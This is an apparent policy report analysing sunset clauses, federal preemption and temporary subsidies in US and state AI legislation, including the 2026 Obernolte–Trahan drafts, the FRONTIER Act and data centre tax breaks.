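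Platforms would also have to believe that Congress would let the law lapse. The five short extensions of the internet tax ban would give them good reason to doubt it. Congress does sometimes keep to an end date, as it did with the old state taxes in 2020, but the internet industry wanted that protection to end. With Section 230, some of the largest technology companies would ask for another extension.

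### Protections that ended

All four protections in the first table outlasted their original end dates, but they are weak evidence of how often Congress renews such measures, because long-lived protections are easier to find than those that expired after a few years and attracted little attention. To estimate the renewal rate, a researcher would need to list every temporary protection that Congress passed in a given period and track what happened to each one.

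Some protections end on time. In 1999 Congress limited lawsuits over failures in computers that couldn't handle dates after 1999. The law covered only failures before 2003, and Congress didn't extend it. By then the problem had passed, and companies had no reason to ask for more time. Frontier AI developers will probably still have reasons to ask for extensions, because each new generation of models may bring new rules that they want to avoid.

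Some temporary protections end early. In 1983 President Reagan put a five-year tariff on large imported motorcycles to protect Harley-Davidson from Japanese competitors. The extra tariff started at 45 percent and fell each year. In 1987 the company asked the government to remove it early. The request was good publicity, and Harley-Davidson gave up little protection because only a small tariff remained.

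President George W. Bush's steel tariffs ended early for a different reason. They hurt groups that had the power to push back. Bush introduced the tariffs in March 2002 for three years and removed them after 21 months. By then, the World Trade Organization had ruled against them, the European Union was preparing tariffs on American goods in response, and American manufacturers that bought steel had complained about higher prices.

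By contrast, the four long-lived protections mostly impose burdens that are uncertain, far in the future or spread across many people. The internet tax ban is a partial exception, because state governments knew they were losing revenue. The National Governors Association objected to federal interference and wanted to narrow the ban, but Congress made it permanent. States that lost their AI laws to a temporary federal override would probably object more strongly, especially if they were already enforcing those laws. Unlike the European Union, they couldn't retaliate, so they would depend on their members of Congress to block a renewal.

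## Which AI rules and bills carry expiry dates, and what happens when they run out?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the pause so that states would have to observe it to receive some federal broadband money. In late June he agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill.

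Cutting the halt from ten years to five didn't save it, but this was a poor test of whether expiry dates win votes. Blackburn objected that the exemptions were too weak to protect children, and a shorter term didn't change that. The final count also overstates the opposition, because the halt was sure to lose by then and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The halt would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Later bills combined an override of state law with federal duties, so their sponsors could set an end date for both, either or neither. That choice affects who benefits if Congress does nothing.

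### The June draft, provision by provision

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft put a separate three-year sunset clause on each of its main safety provisions. The dates below come from its text, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

| Provision | Start | End, counted from enactment | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override of state laws on AI development | On enactment | 3 years | 3 years |
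| Federal AI centre | On enactment | 3 years | 3 years |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Once the centre can receive them, within 180 days | 3 years | At least 2½ years |
| Published risk plans | Within a year | 3 years | About 2 years |
| Twice-yearly outside audits | Within a year | 3 years | About 2 years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | On enactment | None | No limit |

The override would have started up to a year before the main duties. In the meantime, a large developer could have stopped following California's rules on risk plans without yet having to follow the federal ones, though it would still have had to publish a report on each new model it released. The draft also set no deadline for the centre to write its rules on licensing auditors, so a delay could have shortened the period of audits further.

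The law would have expired after three years, but the government could still have fined a developer up to $1 million a day for breaking a rule in the final month. A general federal statute preserves penalties when a temporary law expires.

Other parts would have expired before they could serve their purpose. Developers and auditors, for example, would have had to keep audit records for five years, but the section containing this duty would have expired after three. The oldest audit would have been about two years old by then, so no company would have had to keep any record for the full five years. An investigator looking into a disaster in the fourth year might have found that the developer had lawfully deleted the relevant audit records.

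It is also unclear how the end date would have affected the auditors' immunity from lawsuits. The draft protected an auditor that held a licence when it examined a model, but that protection was in the same expiring section. If an auditor approved a model in the third year and the model caused a disaster in the fourth, the auditor would argue that it had earned its immunity when it did the work, and the victims would argue that the immunity had expired. A cautious firm might have charged more for its last audits or refused to do them.

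Even the permanent whistleblower protection would have lost much of its value. It covered people who reported violations of federal AI law. If the duties to publish plans and undergo audits had lapsed, an employee who discovered their company ignoring its own risk plan might have had no federal violation to report. Bullock had already criticised this section for leaving out employees who report serious dangers that break no law, and more dangers would have fit that description after the third year.

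### Too short for the institutions, too long for the states

Trahan's office defended the override's end date as a way to keep Congress engaged. The draft's critics objected to the three-year term for opposite reasons.

The Cato Institute worried that most of the governance structure would wind down after three years, a concern that applies most clearly to the federal centre. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the centre's annual budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million, and it could have paid technical experts more than the usual government scale. An engineer with a good job at an AI company might still hesitate to join an office due to close in three years. A new auditing firm would have had similar doubts about entering a market that might last for four or five rounds of audits.

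Bullock's work strengthens Cato's objection, though his concerns about the draft are different. He argues that the government needs more than days or months to build the expertise to regulate AI, and should start now because it may need that expertise within two years. A centre that spent its first year hiring and writing rules would have had only two years to use what it had built.

Cato may overstate how completely the system would have disappeared. The centre existed inside the Commerce Department before anyone proposed writing it into law. If the section had lapsed, the department could presumably have kept a smaller version, as long as Congress continued to fund it.

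Bullock objected that the override would last too long. He was less worried about existing state laws than about those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects AI to become more dangerous in those years and the dangers to become harder to deny, so that states would pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026. If he is right, a three-year override would cover the years when state action mattered most.

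He also feared that the override would lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely". But under the draft, the override would end unless Congress renewed it, so lock-in would require Congress to keep extending it without improving the federal duties. The history of the internet tax ban makes that plausible, though the end date would have made lock-in harder than it would be under a permanent law.

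Bullock also disagreed with the sponsors about how much the override covered. Besides the frontier safety laws that the draft would replace with federal versions, Trahan's office named two California laws that the override would block wholly or partly, one on summaries of training data and one on watermarks for AI-generated content. Bullock's list was longer and included parts of a Texas law against AI systems designed to produce sexual material about children.

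The draft overrode any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, a phrase that no earlier statute had used in this way. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect rather than its wording. He cited a Supreme Court case on a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court ruled that the sales ban did so in practice. By the same reasoning, a state safety law for chatbots might be overridden if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

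Limiting the override of state laws to three years did little to calm the opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, on the day the draft was released, that the override had already brought Trahan significant pushback. Along with the failure of the five-year compromise, this suggests that opponents cared more about which laws Congress would override than about how long the override would last.

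### A permanent override in July

Obernolte and Trahan changed course when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents it as a product of the same framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill-tracking site LegiScan lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026).

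The override in Section 9 of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no end date, but it covers much less than the June version. States could not put new duties on AI developers in three areas: telling the public or officials about catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits for those risks, and reporting safety incidents. They could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children from it, and set terms for their own AI purchases.

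The word "new" in the override could be read two ways. It might mean that a state can't add to the duties in the federal bill, or that it can't add to the duties it had already imposed when the bill passed. On the second reading, California could continue to enforce its existing law. The sponsors' June draft avoided this ambiguity by barring states from keeping such laws in effect at all.

By December, the sponsors had changed the FRONTIER Act's override again. Hashim and colleagues found that the revised bill, like its two main rivals, would not override stronger state laws. In about a year and a half, the leading proposals had gone from a broad ten-year halt to a broad three-year override, then to a narrow permanent one, and then to letting states go further than Congress. The biggest concessions were about what Congress would override, and the later proposals had no end date.

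### Orders that last 45 or 90 days

The July bill did put short time limits on the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders against models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. These orders could cover even a model that a company used only internally.

Based on a preliminary judgement, the Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A Secretary who missed that deadline could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

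A final order would require a written finding that the danger existed. It would last only 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time, so the Secretary would normally have to make four findings to restrict a model for a year. The developer could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, and could at any point ask the Secretary to lift it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison.

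These limits protect companies from an order that stays in force after the reasons for it are gone, but they could also let an order on a dangerous model lapse because an overworked department missed a deadline. Under the override in the same bill, by contrast, states would remain blocked until Congress acted.

### The order against Fable 5

The government can act on frontier AI without a law designed for it. On 12 June 2026, eight days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, it issued an export control order covering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone.

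Officials were worried about an alleged vulnerability in Fable 5. The Cato Institute described the evaluation behind the order as obscure and debatable, and pointed out that the government had never used export controls in this way. Bullock left open whether the order was justified. He objected that officials seemed to have been caught by surprise and had improvised, using powers that "were not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind". He also objected that Anthropic had received no due process.

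The July bill looks partly like a response. The Secretary would usually have to warn a developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before restricting its model. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other kind of order issued on that ground.

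This limit depends on the government's reason for restricting a model, so a President could try to avoid it by citing ordinary foreign policy concerns instead of an imminent catastrophe. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason. Still, the bill would have made a repeat of the June order much riskier for the government.

Officials have continued to act while Congress debates. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The June draft would also have required audits, but only from a year after Congress passed it. Hashim and colleagues add that one of the new bills, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

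A company that hopes to escape federal control by letting an AI law lapse may be disappointed, because the export control law has no expiry date and officials have shown they are willing to use it. A lapse could even leave developers more exposed to federal control if the expiring law had limited the President's powers.

### Other bills in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which predates the Obernolte and Trahan bills, contains the clearest example of a planned temporary programme. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as escaping human control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

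Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes preparation for renewal, which the June draft mostly lacked. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on its test results. It would update the plan every year, so Congress would have seen about seven versions by the end date. The department would also have to suggest standards, licensing rules and ways to monitor computing power, which would give lawmakers specific options.

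But the end date applies only to the programme. A separate section, which has no end date, requires developers to take part in the programme, forbids them to release an advanced system if they don't, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. If the programme closed after seven years, developers would still have a duty to take part in it.

If the programme closed, a court would probably decide that the duty had ended with it, which would leave no federal testing rule. Read literally, though, the bill would then make it illegal for anyone to release an advanced AI system, because nobody could meet the condition for doing so. The sponsors probably didn't intend this uncertainty, but it would greatly change the bargaining over renewal. Developers would urgently want renewal under the literal reading, but many would be content with a lapse if they expected the duty to end too.

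The sponsors of the newer SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the bill in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions no end date, but Jacobs described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". She also called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

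It is unclear whether Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, or the revised FRONTIER Act has an end date. An end date would matter less in these three bills than in the June draft because they leave stronger state laws in force. Those laws would apply both before and after a lapse, so the law would change much only for companies in states with weaker rules or none. Cruz's SANDBOX Act, by contrast, would give AI companies time-limited exemptions from federal rules.

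### Utah's renewal and Europe's delay

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, has already reached an expiry date and remained in force. It required businesses to disclose that they were using generative AI if a customer asked, and licensed professionals such as doctors to do so without being asked. It also created a state office that can relax some rules for companies while they test new products.

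The Act was due to expire on 1 May 2025. That spring, Utah's legislators extended it to July 2027 and, in a separate law, narrowed the duty to disclose. The duty now applies only when a customer clearly asks, except that professionals must volunteer the information in high-risk dealings, such as those involving medical advice or sensitive personal data.

Supporters of expiry dates could fairly cite this as a case in which legislators returned to a rule and revised it. But the Act had been in force for only about ten months by then, too little time to learn much about its effects. The revision also eased the Act's demands on businesses, so the renewal doesn't show what would happen to a rule that powerful companies wanted to end. July 2027 will be a slightly better test because legislators will have three years of experience to consider.

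Other governments have argued over when AI rules should start. The European Union had planned to apply its AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. It postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028, partly because companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers, had already started in August 2025.

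European companies that wanted to delay the duties due to start in August 2026 needed legislators to pass a change before then. If the duties had already been in force and about to expire, the companies could have ended them by persuading legislators not to renew them.

Opponents of a rule can still use the extra time to fight it. Colorado moved the start of its 2024 law on algorithmic bias from February to June 2026, then replaced the law with one that Bullock calls less onerous and friendlier to business. Repeated delays can weaken a rule as much as a lapse can, and with less public attention, because nobody loses a protection they already had.

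### Four ways to place the end dates

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires frontier developers to publish risk plans and hire auditors, and bars states from making their own rules on those subjects. The table shows what would happen after three years if Congress did nothing.

| What expires | Fallback | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| The duties and the override | State laws | States, and developers that prefer state rules |
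| Only the override | Federal duties and state laws | Supporters of stricter rules |
| Only the duties | No federal or state duties on these subjects | Developers |
| Neither | The same federal law | Whoever prefers the current law |

Under the June draft, the federal rules and the override of state laws would both have expired. The fallback would have been state laws from 2026, because states could not have passed new ones during the override. Those laws are weaker than the federal rules would have been. Bullock notes that California's law lets a company comply with a very general risk plan, and he cites the plan from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Illinois requires audits but gives its officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so developers may choose the auditors who cause them the least trouble.

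A developer might therefore welcome the first year after a lapse. Later years would be harder to predict, as states passed the laws that the override had blocked. A company that expected strict new laws in several large states would want Congress to renew the law, while one that expected little to change might prefer to let all of it expire. Supporters of the audits would also have to choose between keeping the federal duties and freeing the states to go further.

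Both sides would have enough at stake to negotiate. But the June draft's override, transparency duties and audits each had their own expiry clause, so Congress could have renewed any one of them separately. If developers had persuaded lawmakers to attach only the override to a must-pass bill, the audits would have expired and the states would have stayed blocked.

**Only the override expires.** Developers would keep their federal duties, and would also face state rules unless Congress renewed the override. They would have to ask Congress for the renewal, so lawmakers could ask for stronger duties in return, much as they raised reactor owners' contributions when renewing the nuclear liability law. An accidental lapse would be less likely than with a rule that mainly benefits the public, because developers are well organised and would not overlook the deadline.

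Lawmakers would still have to use the opportunity. Congress repeatedly extended the spaceflight companies' protection from safety rules and asked for very little in return. As in the bargaining model, the outcome would depend on whether someone who could block the renewal was willing to let the override end. State governments would want such a person in Congress but would have no vote there.

**If only the duties expire**, the public is left with the worst fallback. Federal law would no longer require developers to publish plans or hire auditors, and states could not require it either. To keep it that way, companies would only need to stop Congress from acting. Depending on how widely the override reached, people could still bring ordinary lawsuits and states could still pass laws on other subjects. The executive branch might also step in, as it did with Fable 5, but an emergency order is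 no substitute for regular audits.

A sponsor would find it hard to defend this arrangement openly. It could still happen by accident if Congress made the override permanent in a separate bill and then let the temporary duties lapse.

**Neither the duties nor the limits on the states expire.** The July bill appears to fall into this category. Companies and auditors could plan for the long term, and nobody could end the duties by blocking a renewal vote. Congress would have to pass a new bill to strengthen the duties, weaken them or lift the limits on the states.

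Such a law can still become weaker over time. The July bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, the department could not extend the law to cover that developer. Unless Congress acted, efficient newcomers would then have an advantage, because they would have no federal duties, and perhaps no state ones if courts read the bill's override of state law broadly.

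The department could also weaken the duties without changing the law. Under the July bill, only federally licensed assessors could judge whether the very largest developers were controlling catastrophic risks well enough. If officials licensed nobody, those assessments could not take place, and states still could not require their own. Developers would have to publish risk plans and pay for simpler yearly audits, but on the most important question the override would protect them without the duty meant to justify it.

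## What could temporary subsidies and privileges buy from frontier AI developers?

A government can also offer companies something in return for accepting a duty. The clearest American example is a tax credit for chip manufacturing, which closes to new projects on 31 December 2026 but comes with limits on recipients' business in China that will last well into the 2030s. The deals offered to AI companies require much less in return.

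### A deadline for chip factories

In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress created a tax credit for companies that build US factories for chips or chipmaking equipment. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it as a payment instead, so the credit helps companies that a deduction would not. The 2025 tax law raised the rate from 25 to 35 percent for property put into use after 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit*. Congress didn't change the deadline for starting construction on a qualifying factory, which is 31 December 2026 according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*.

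The higher rate also applied to factories that companies were already building. Suppose a company began a $20 billion factory in 2023, when it expected a credit of $5 billion, and opened it in 2026. It would now receive $7 billion. The extra $2 billion couldn't have influenced the decision to build, because the company had already made it.

As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't extended the credit, though an extension has plenty of support. In August the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee called for one, as Leddy reports in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. On 19 November Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years. They represent Texas and Arizona, where Samsung and TSMC have major factories (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026). A House bill would extend the credit through 2031 and expand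 it to cover the materials that go into chips.

Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants the credit to last until 2032. According to Park, he argues that a long guarantee would attract more new factories than a higher rate for a short time, because choosing a site, getting permits and building take years. In 2025, Congress instead raised the rate when the credit had eighteen months left. An industry representative told Leddy's publication that the approaching deadline was "creating real uncertainty for companies planning projects today".

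The case for renewal relies heavily on large investment totals. The *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026), which trade groups for chips, AI, cloud computing and other industries sent to congressional leaders, attributes more than $640 billion of investment to the tax credit. But grants, the threat of tariffs and soaring demand from AI companies also gave chipmakers reasons to invest, and the total doesn't separate the credit's effect from the effects of these other factors.

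*CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary, argues that letting the credit expire would be the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI boom. AI developers benefit if the credit makes chips cheaper or more plentiful. But the money goes to chipmakers, so the conditions bind them rather than developers, who can buy chips from a subsidised factory without promising the government anything.

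### Ten years of conditions

Recapture means taking back a subsidy from a recipient that breaks its conditions. The *Internal Revenue Code* contains two recapture rules for the chip credit. Under the ordinary rule for investment credits, a company that sells the factory or stops using it for its original purpose in the first year must repay the whole credit. The share it must repay falls by 20 percentage points a year and reaches zero after five years.

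The rule on China is harsher. A company must repay the whole credit if, within ten years of opening the US factory, it materially expands its chipmaking capacity in China or another country that the law treats as a security concern. Expansions that mainly involve older types of chip don't count. A company can also avoid repayment by abandoning the expansion within 45 days of an official notice.

Suppose a company starts building a $10 billion factory in December 2026 and opens it in 2028. It receives $3.5 billion. If it sells the factory in the third year, it must repay $2.1 billion. If it builds an advanced chip factory in China in 2037, nine years after opening the American one, it must repay the full $3.5 billion. The government would have closed the offer to new projects more than a decade earlier, but the repayment condition would still apply without a renewal vote.

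A company that expects to make more than $3.5 billion from the Chinese factory could build it anyway and repay the credit. And because the penalty drops from the full amount to nothing on one day in 2038, a company that was nearly ready in 2037 would probably wait. The condition may still be good enough to restrict a strategic rival for ten years.

The CHIPS Act also gave some chipmakers grants with similar conditions, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology explains in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*. For ten years after the award, a recipient can raise the capacity of an existing factory in a country of concern by no more than 5 percent, or 10 percent if the factory makes older chips. With few exceptions, it can't build a new factory there. It also can't do joint research on sensitive technologies with certain foreign organisations. The government can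 recover the full grant if a company breaks these rules.

Intel's grant kept conditions that Congress had written into the CHIPS Act, but officials could bargain away much of the rest. Intel signed its agreement with the Commerce Department in November 2024. Nine months later, the Trump administration paid out $5.7 billion early, and the two sides removed most of the conditions. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company no longer had to reach project milestones, share unusually high profits with the government or follow the agreement's workforce policies. The statutory limits on foreign expansion, joint research and share buybacks stayed.

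The government took about 10 percent of Intel's shares in return for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal. According to Intel's notes of one call, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against "thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and got better terms, including immediate payment. A judge will hear the case on 10 December.

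A promised grant gives officials power over a company until they pay it, and they may use that power for purposes Congress never discussed. An AI developer offered a similar deal would want its money early. The government would then have to enforce its conditions by taking the money back after a breach, which it could do only if it detected the breach. This would be harder with an AI developer than with a chipmaker, because quietly moving a safety team to product work is much easier to conceal than building a chip factory in China.

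### Data centres

State governments offer AI companies more direct help. About 38 to 40 states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment or electricity (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). The conditions for these exemptions usually concern investment and jobs.

| State | Main conditions | Reported cost | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $100 million of investment and a $1.5 million yearly payroll | Nearly $1.6 billion in 2025 | Suspended |
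| Texas | $200 million and 20 jobs for 10 to 15 years, or $500 million and 40 jobs for 20 years | Over $1 billion a year | In force |
| Virginia | Usually $150 million and 50 jobs, until 2035, or up to 2050 for the largest investors | About $1 billion a year | In force, with a new tax on data centres' electricity |

Such conditions made more sense when data centres were smaller. Texas charges a state sales tax of 6.25 percent, so a company that spends $200 million on exempt equipment saves $12.5 million. It must create 20 jobs to qualify, so it saves $625,000 a job. An AI company that spends $10 billion saves $625 million but must create only 40 jobs to qualify, so it saves almost $16 million a job. It saves more each time it replaces its servers.

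States also failed to predict how much they would spend. Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers* (2026) reports that Ohio had projected its exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025. The actual cost for 2025 was more than eleven times as high. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, expect the Texas exemption to become the most expensive in the country. The cost of an uncapped tax break grows with the industry, even without a vote to increase it.

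Several states responded in 2026 without waiting for their exemptions to expire, much as Congress had cut the wind credit short a year earlier. By June, the governors of two leading Midwestern data centre states had frozen tax breaks (Shea, 2026, *Data center tax breaks under fire in the Midwest*). Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal later that month (Corbley, 2026, *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*). Washington had already ended its exemption for replacement servers, and its governor now wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centres.

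Arizona's budget freezes the exemption through 2029, according to *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026). If the exemption resumes automatically after that, the freeze is itself a temporary measure, and data centres gain if legislators do nothing. Virginia kept its exemption but created what *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) calls the first statewide tax aimed at data centres' electricity use.

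A state could ask for safety commitments in return for an exemption, but its position is weak because the company can build in another state, and the data centre's owner may be a cloud provider with little control over the models its customers train. States have more influence over local matters. Washington's governor wants data centres to pay for the power they use, meet water standards and publish their water and energy use. He is proposing this while taking a subsidy away, so he evidently doesn't think the state has to pay data centres to accept these conditions.

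### The tax break that Congress made permanent

In July 2025, Congress gave up possible leverage over AI developers by making two tax breaks permanent. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. Under the previous law, the share they could deduct immediately was due to fall to 20 percent in 2026 and zero in 2027. The new law also restored immediate deductions for domestic research costs, which companies had been spreading over five years since 2022.

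As with the earlier bonus depreciation, companies gain only by getting their tax savings sooner. On $10 billion of servers, this is worth about $230 million at a 21 percent tax rate and a 7 percent discount rate. Congress asked for no AI safety measures in return, and companies no longer have to ask it to renew the benefit.

I doubt the expiry date on the deductions gave Congress as much leverage as it appears to. Bakeries and carmakers can claim them too, so letting the deductions lapse to pressure five AI developers would have angered many other businesses. Congress could have set special conditions for AI companies, but it can still do that by amending the permanent law. The deductions also do little for a developer without taxable profits, as the studies of temporary depreciation rules found.

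### Waivers from federal rules

Governments can also offer privileges, which cost them little or no money. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask for waivers from federal rules that hinder an AI product. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years.

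In return, a company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, explain how it would control them, and report harmful incidents. Supporters hope regulators would learn from these trials which rules are out of date. The renewals would give the government a reason to review the results every two years, and a company that had hidden an accident could lose its waiver.

Public Citizen objected that the bill would turn the public into test subjects. Critics also disliked that it would let the White House science office overrule an agency that refused a waiver. An office that exists to promote American technology may not judge strictly whether an experiment has failed. The history of temporary protections for other industries suggests that many companies would still have their waivers in the tenth year.

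The more basic problem is that waivers offer frontier developers little, because federal law has no general safety rules for training AI models. A waiver would be worth much more to a company that wants to use AI to diagnose patients or approve loans, because regulators already supervise those activities. If Congress required audits of frontier developers, waivers would become more valuable to them, but waiving the audits would give up the oversight that the incentive was meant to secure.

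### Protection from lawsuits

Liability protection is a better match for audits. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify frontier developers that met their safety standards. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, offered certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in 2025. The June 2026 federal draft protected the auditors but not the developers they audited.

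Supporters argue that courts are slow and unpredictable judges of AI safety, and that developers would accept detailed standards in exchange for legal certainty. Opponents answer that a developer with legal protection has less reason to address a danger its auditor missed. Auditors might also compete for customers by being lenient. The two sides disagree partly about whether a good auditor makes a developer more careful than the fear of a lawsuit does, and nobody has tested that on frontier AI.

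The value of legal protection depends on which lawsuits it covers. If a developer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost it $20 billion in damages, protection from those damages is worth about $20 million a year, ignoring any extra it would pay for peace of mind. A smaller developer would value it less, because it would go bankrupt before paying $20 billion. Protection from common lawsuits, such as those over harmful advice from a chatbot, might be worth far more, but those lawsuits may have little to do with the catastrophic risks the audits are meant to find.

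A 2002 law lets the Department of Homeland Security limit the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism products. Each approval lasts five to eight years, but products sold during that period stay protected afterwards. The June draft, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether an auditor's immunity would outlast the law.

Applied to AI, the same rule would protect a model indefinitely if its developer was certified when it released the model. The developer could then stop its audits and keep its protection for every model already in use. Unless the law also required it to keep monitoring those models, the protection would outlast the developer's duties, whereas the chip credit leaves companies with duties after the government stops offering it.

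The government may also have little time left to encourage audits by offering legal protection in return. Once frontier developers have met the White House's end-of-year deadline for hiring outside auditors, such an offer would mostly reward them for what they already do, though it might persuade them to continue if a later president dropped the demand.

### What a safety credit would be worth

Few published proposals call for tax credits specifically for AI safety research. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but this is a target rather than a subsidy. Public grants have gone mainly to researchers outside the leading companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research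 in 2025. In the United States, safety research can already qualify for the general research tax credit if it meets the usual tests.

If Congress created a 20 percent tax credit for safety research, a leading developer that spent $500 million a year on such research would receive a credit worth $100 million a year. By comparison, Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $403 billion and capital spending of about $91 billion in 2025.

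| Comparison for 2025 | Amount | $100 million as a share | Time taken to earn or spend $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's revenue | $403 billion | 0.02 percent | About 2 hours |
| Alphabet's capital spending | $91 billion | 0.1 percent | About 10 hours |
| OpenAI's revenue | About $13 billion | 0.8 percent | Under 3 days |

These figures flatter the credit, because both companies have been growing quickly. Alphabet planned to roughly double its capital spending in 2026.

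The credit could still affect how much safety research a company does, because the head of a safety team could justify another project more easily if the government paid a fifth of the cost. But the credit wouldn't be enough to make a developer accept an expensive duty. If delaying a new model cost OpenAI money at just a tenth of the rate it earned revenue in 2025, $100 million would cover about four weeks of delay. It would cover much less time if the delay also let a competitor take OpenAI's customers.

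Much of the money would also go to research that the company had already planned. If it would have spent $450 million without the credit and spends $500 million with it, the government pays $100 million for $50 million of extra research, or $2 for each extra dollar. Congress could limit the credit to spending above $450 million, which would cut it to $10 million. But officials can't observe what a company would have spent without the credit, so they would have to estimate it from past budgets. A company that expected the credit could lower that estimate by spending less in those years.

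Safety research would also be hard to define. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product. A company could move such work into its safety budget without hiring anyone. Grants to universities and independent laboratories would probably buy more additional research for the same money, since many researchers there have no other way to pay for it. Those grants would improve knowledge of AI safety but give the government little direct influence over what developers do with the results.

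### Power, land and contracts

A government may be able to offer developers more through faster permits than through money. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that losing the exemptions could raise the cost of new data centre projects by 7 percent or more. On $10 billion of chips, 7 percent is $700 million. If those chips become obsolete after five years, each month without electricity wastes about $167 million of their value. A permit that got them running five months sooner would therefore be worth more than the tax exemption.

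President Biden tried a version of this bargain. In January 2025 he ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, with help on permits and grid connections. The order set security standards for the sites and called for evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later, before these conditions could have much effect, and continued to offer federal land without them under his own policy.

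Land and power give the government less leverage once a data centre is running, because the company already has most of what it wanted and few officials would cut off a site that employs local people and serves millions of customers. Any duty would therefore have to be in the lease or permit from the start, with a penalty that officials would be willing to use. Federal officials also control only part of the process, because states, utilities and grid operators decide most power connections.

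The federal government has more say over who gets chips for data centres abroad than over who gets them inside the United States. Exporters often need a licence for advanced chips, whereas Nvidia and its customers settle most domestic sales between themselves. The government could attach security conditions to export licences, and a developer would have to keep meeting them to keep expanding overseas.

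Public contracts come up for renewal regularly, and the government can ask for something in return each time. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those sums are small compared with the companies' investment plans, but a company that loses the government's approval can also lose other customers.

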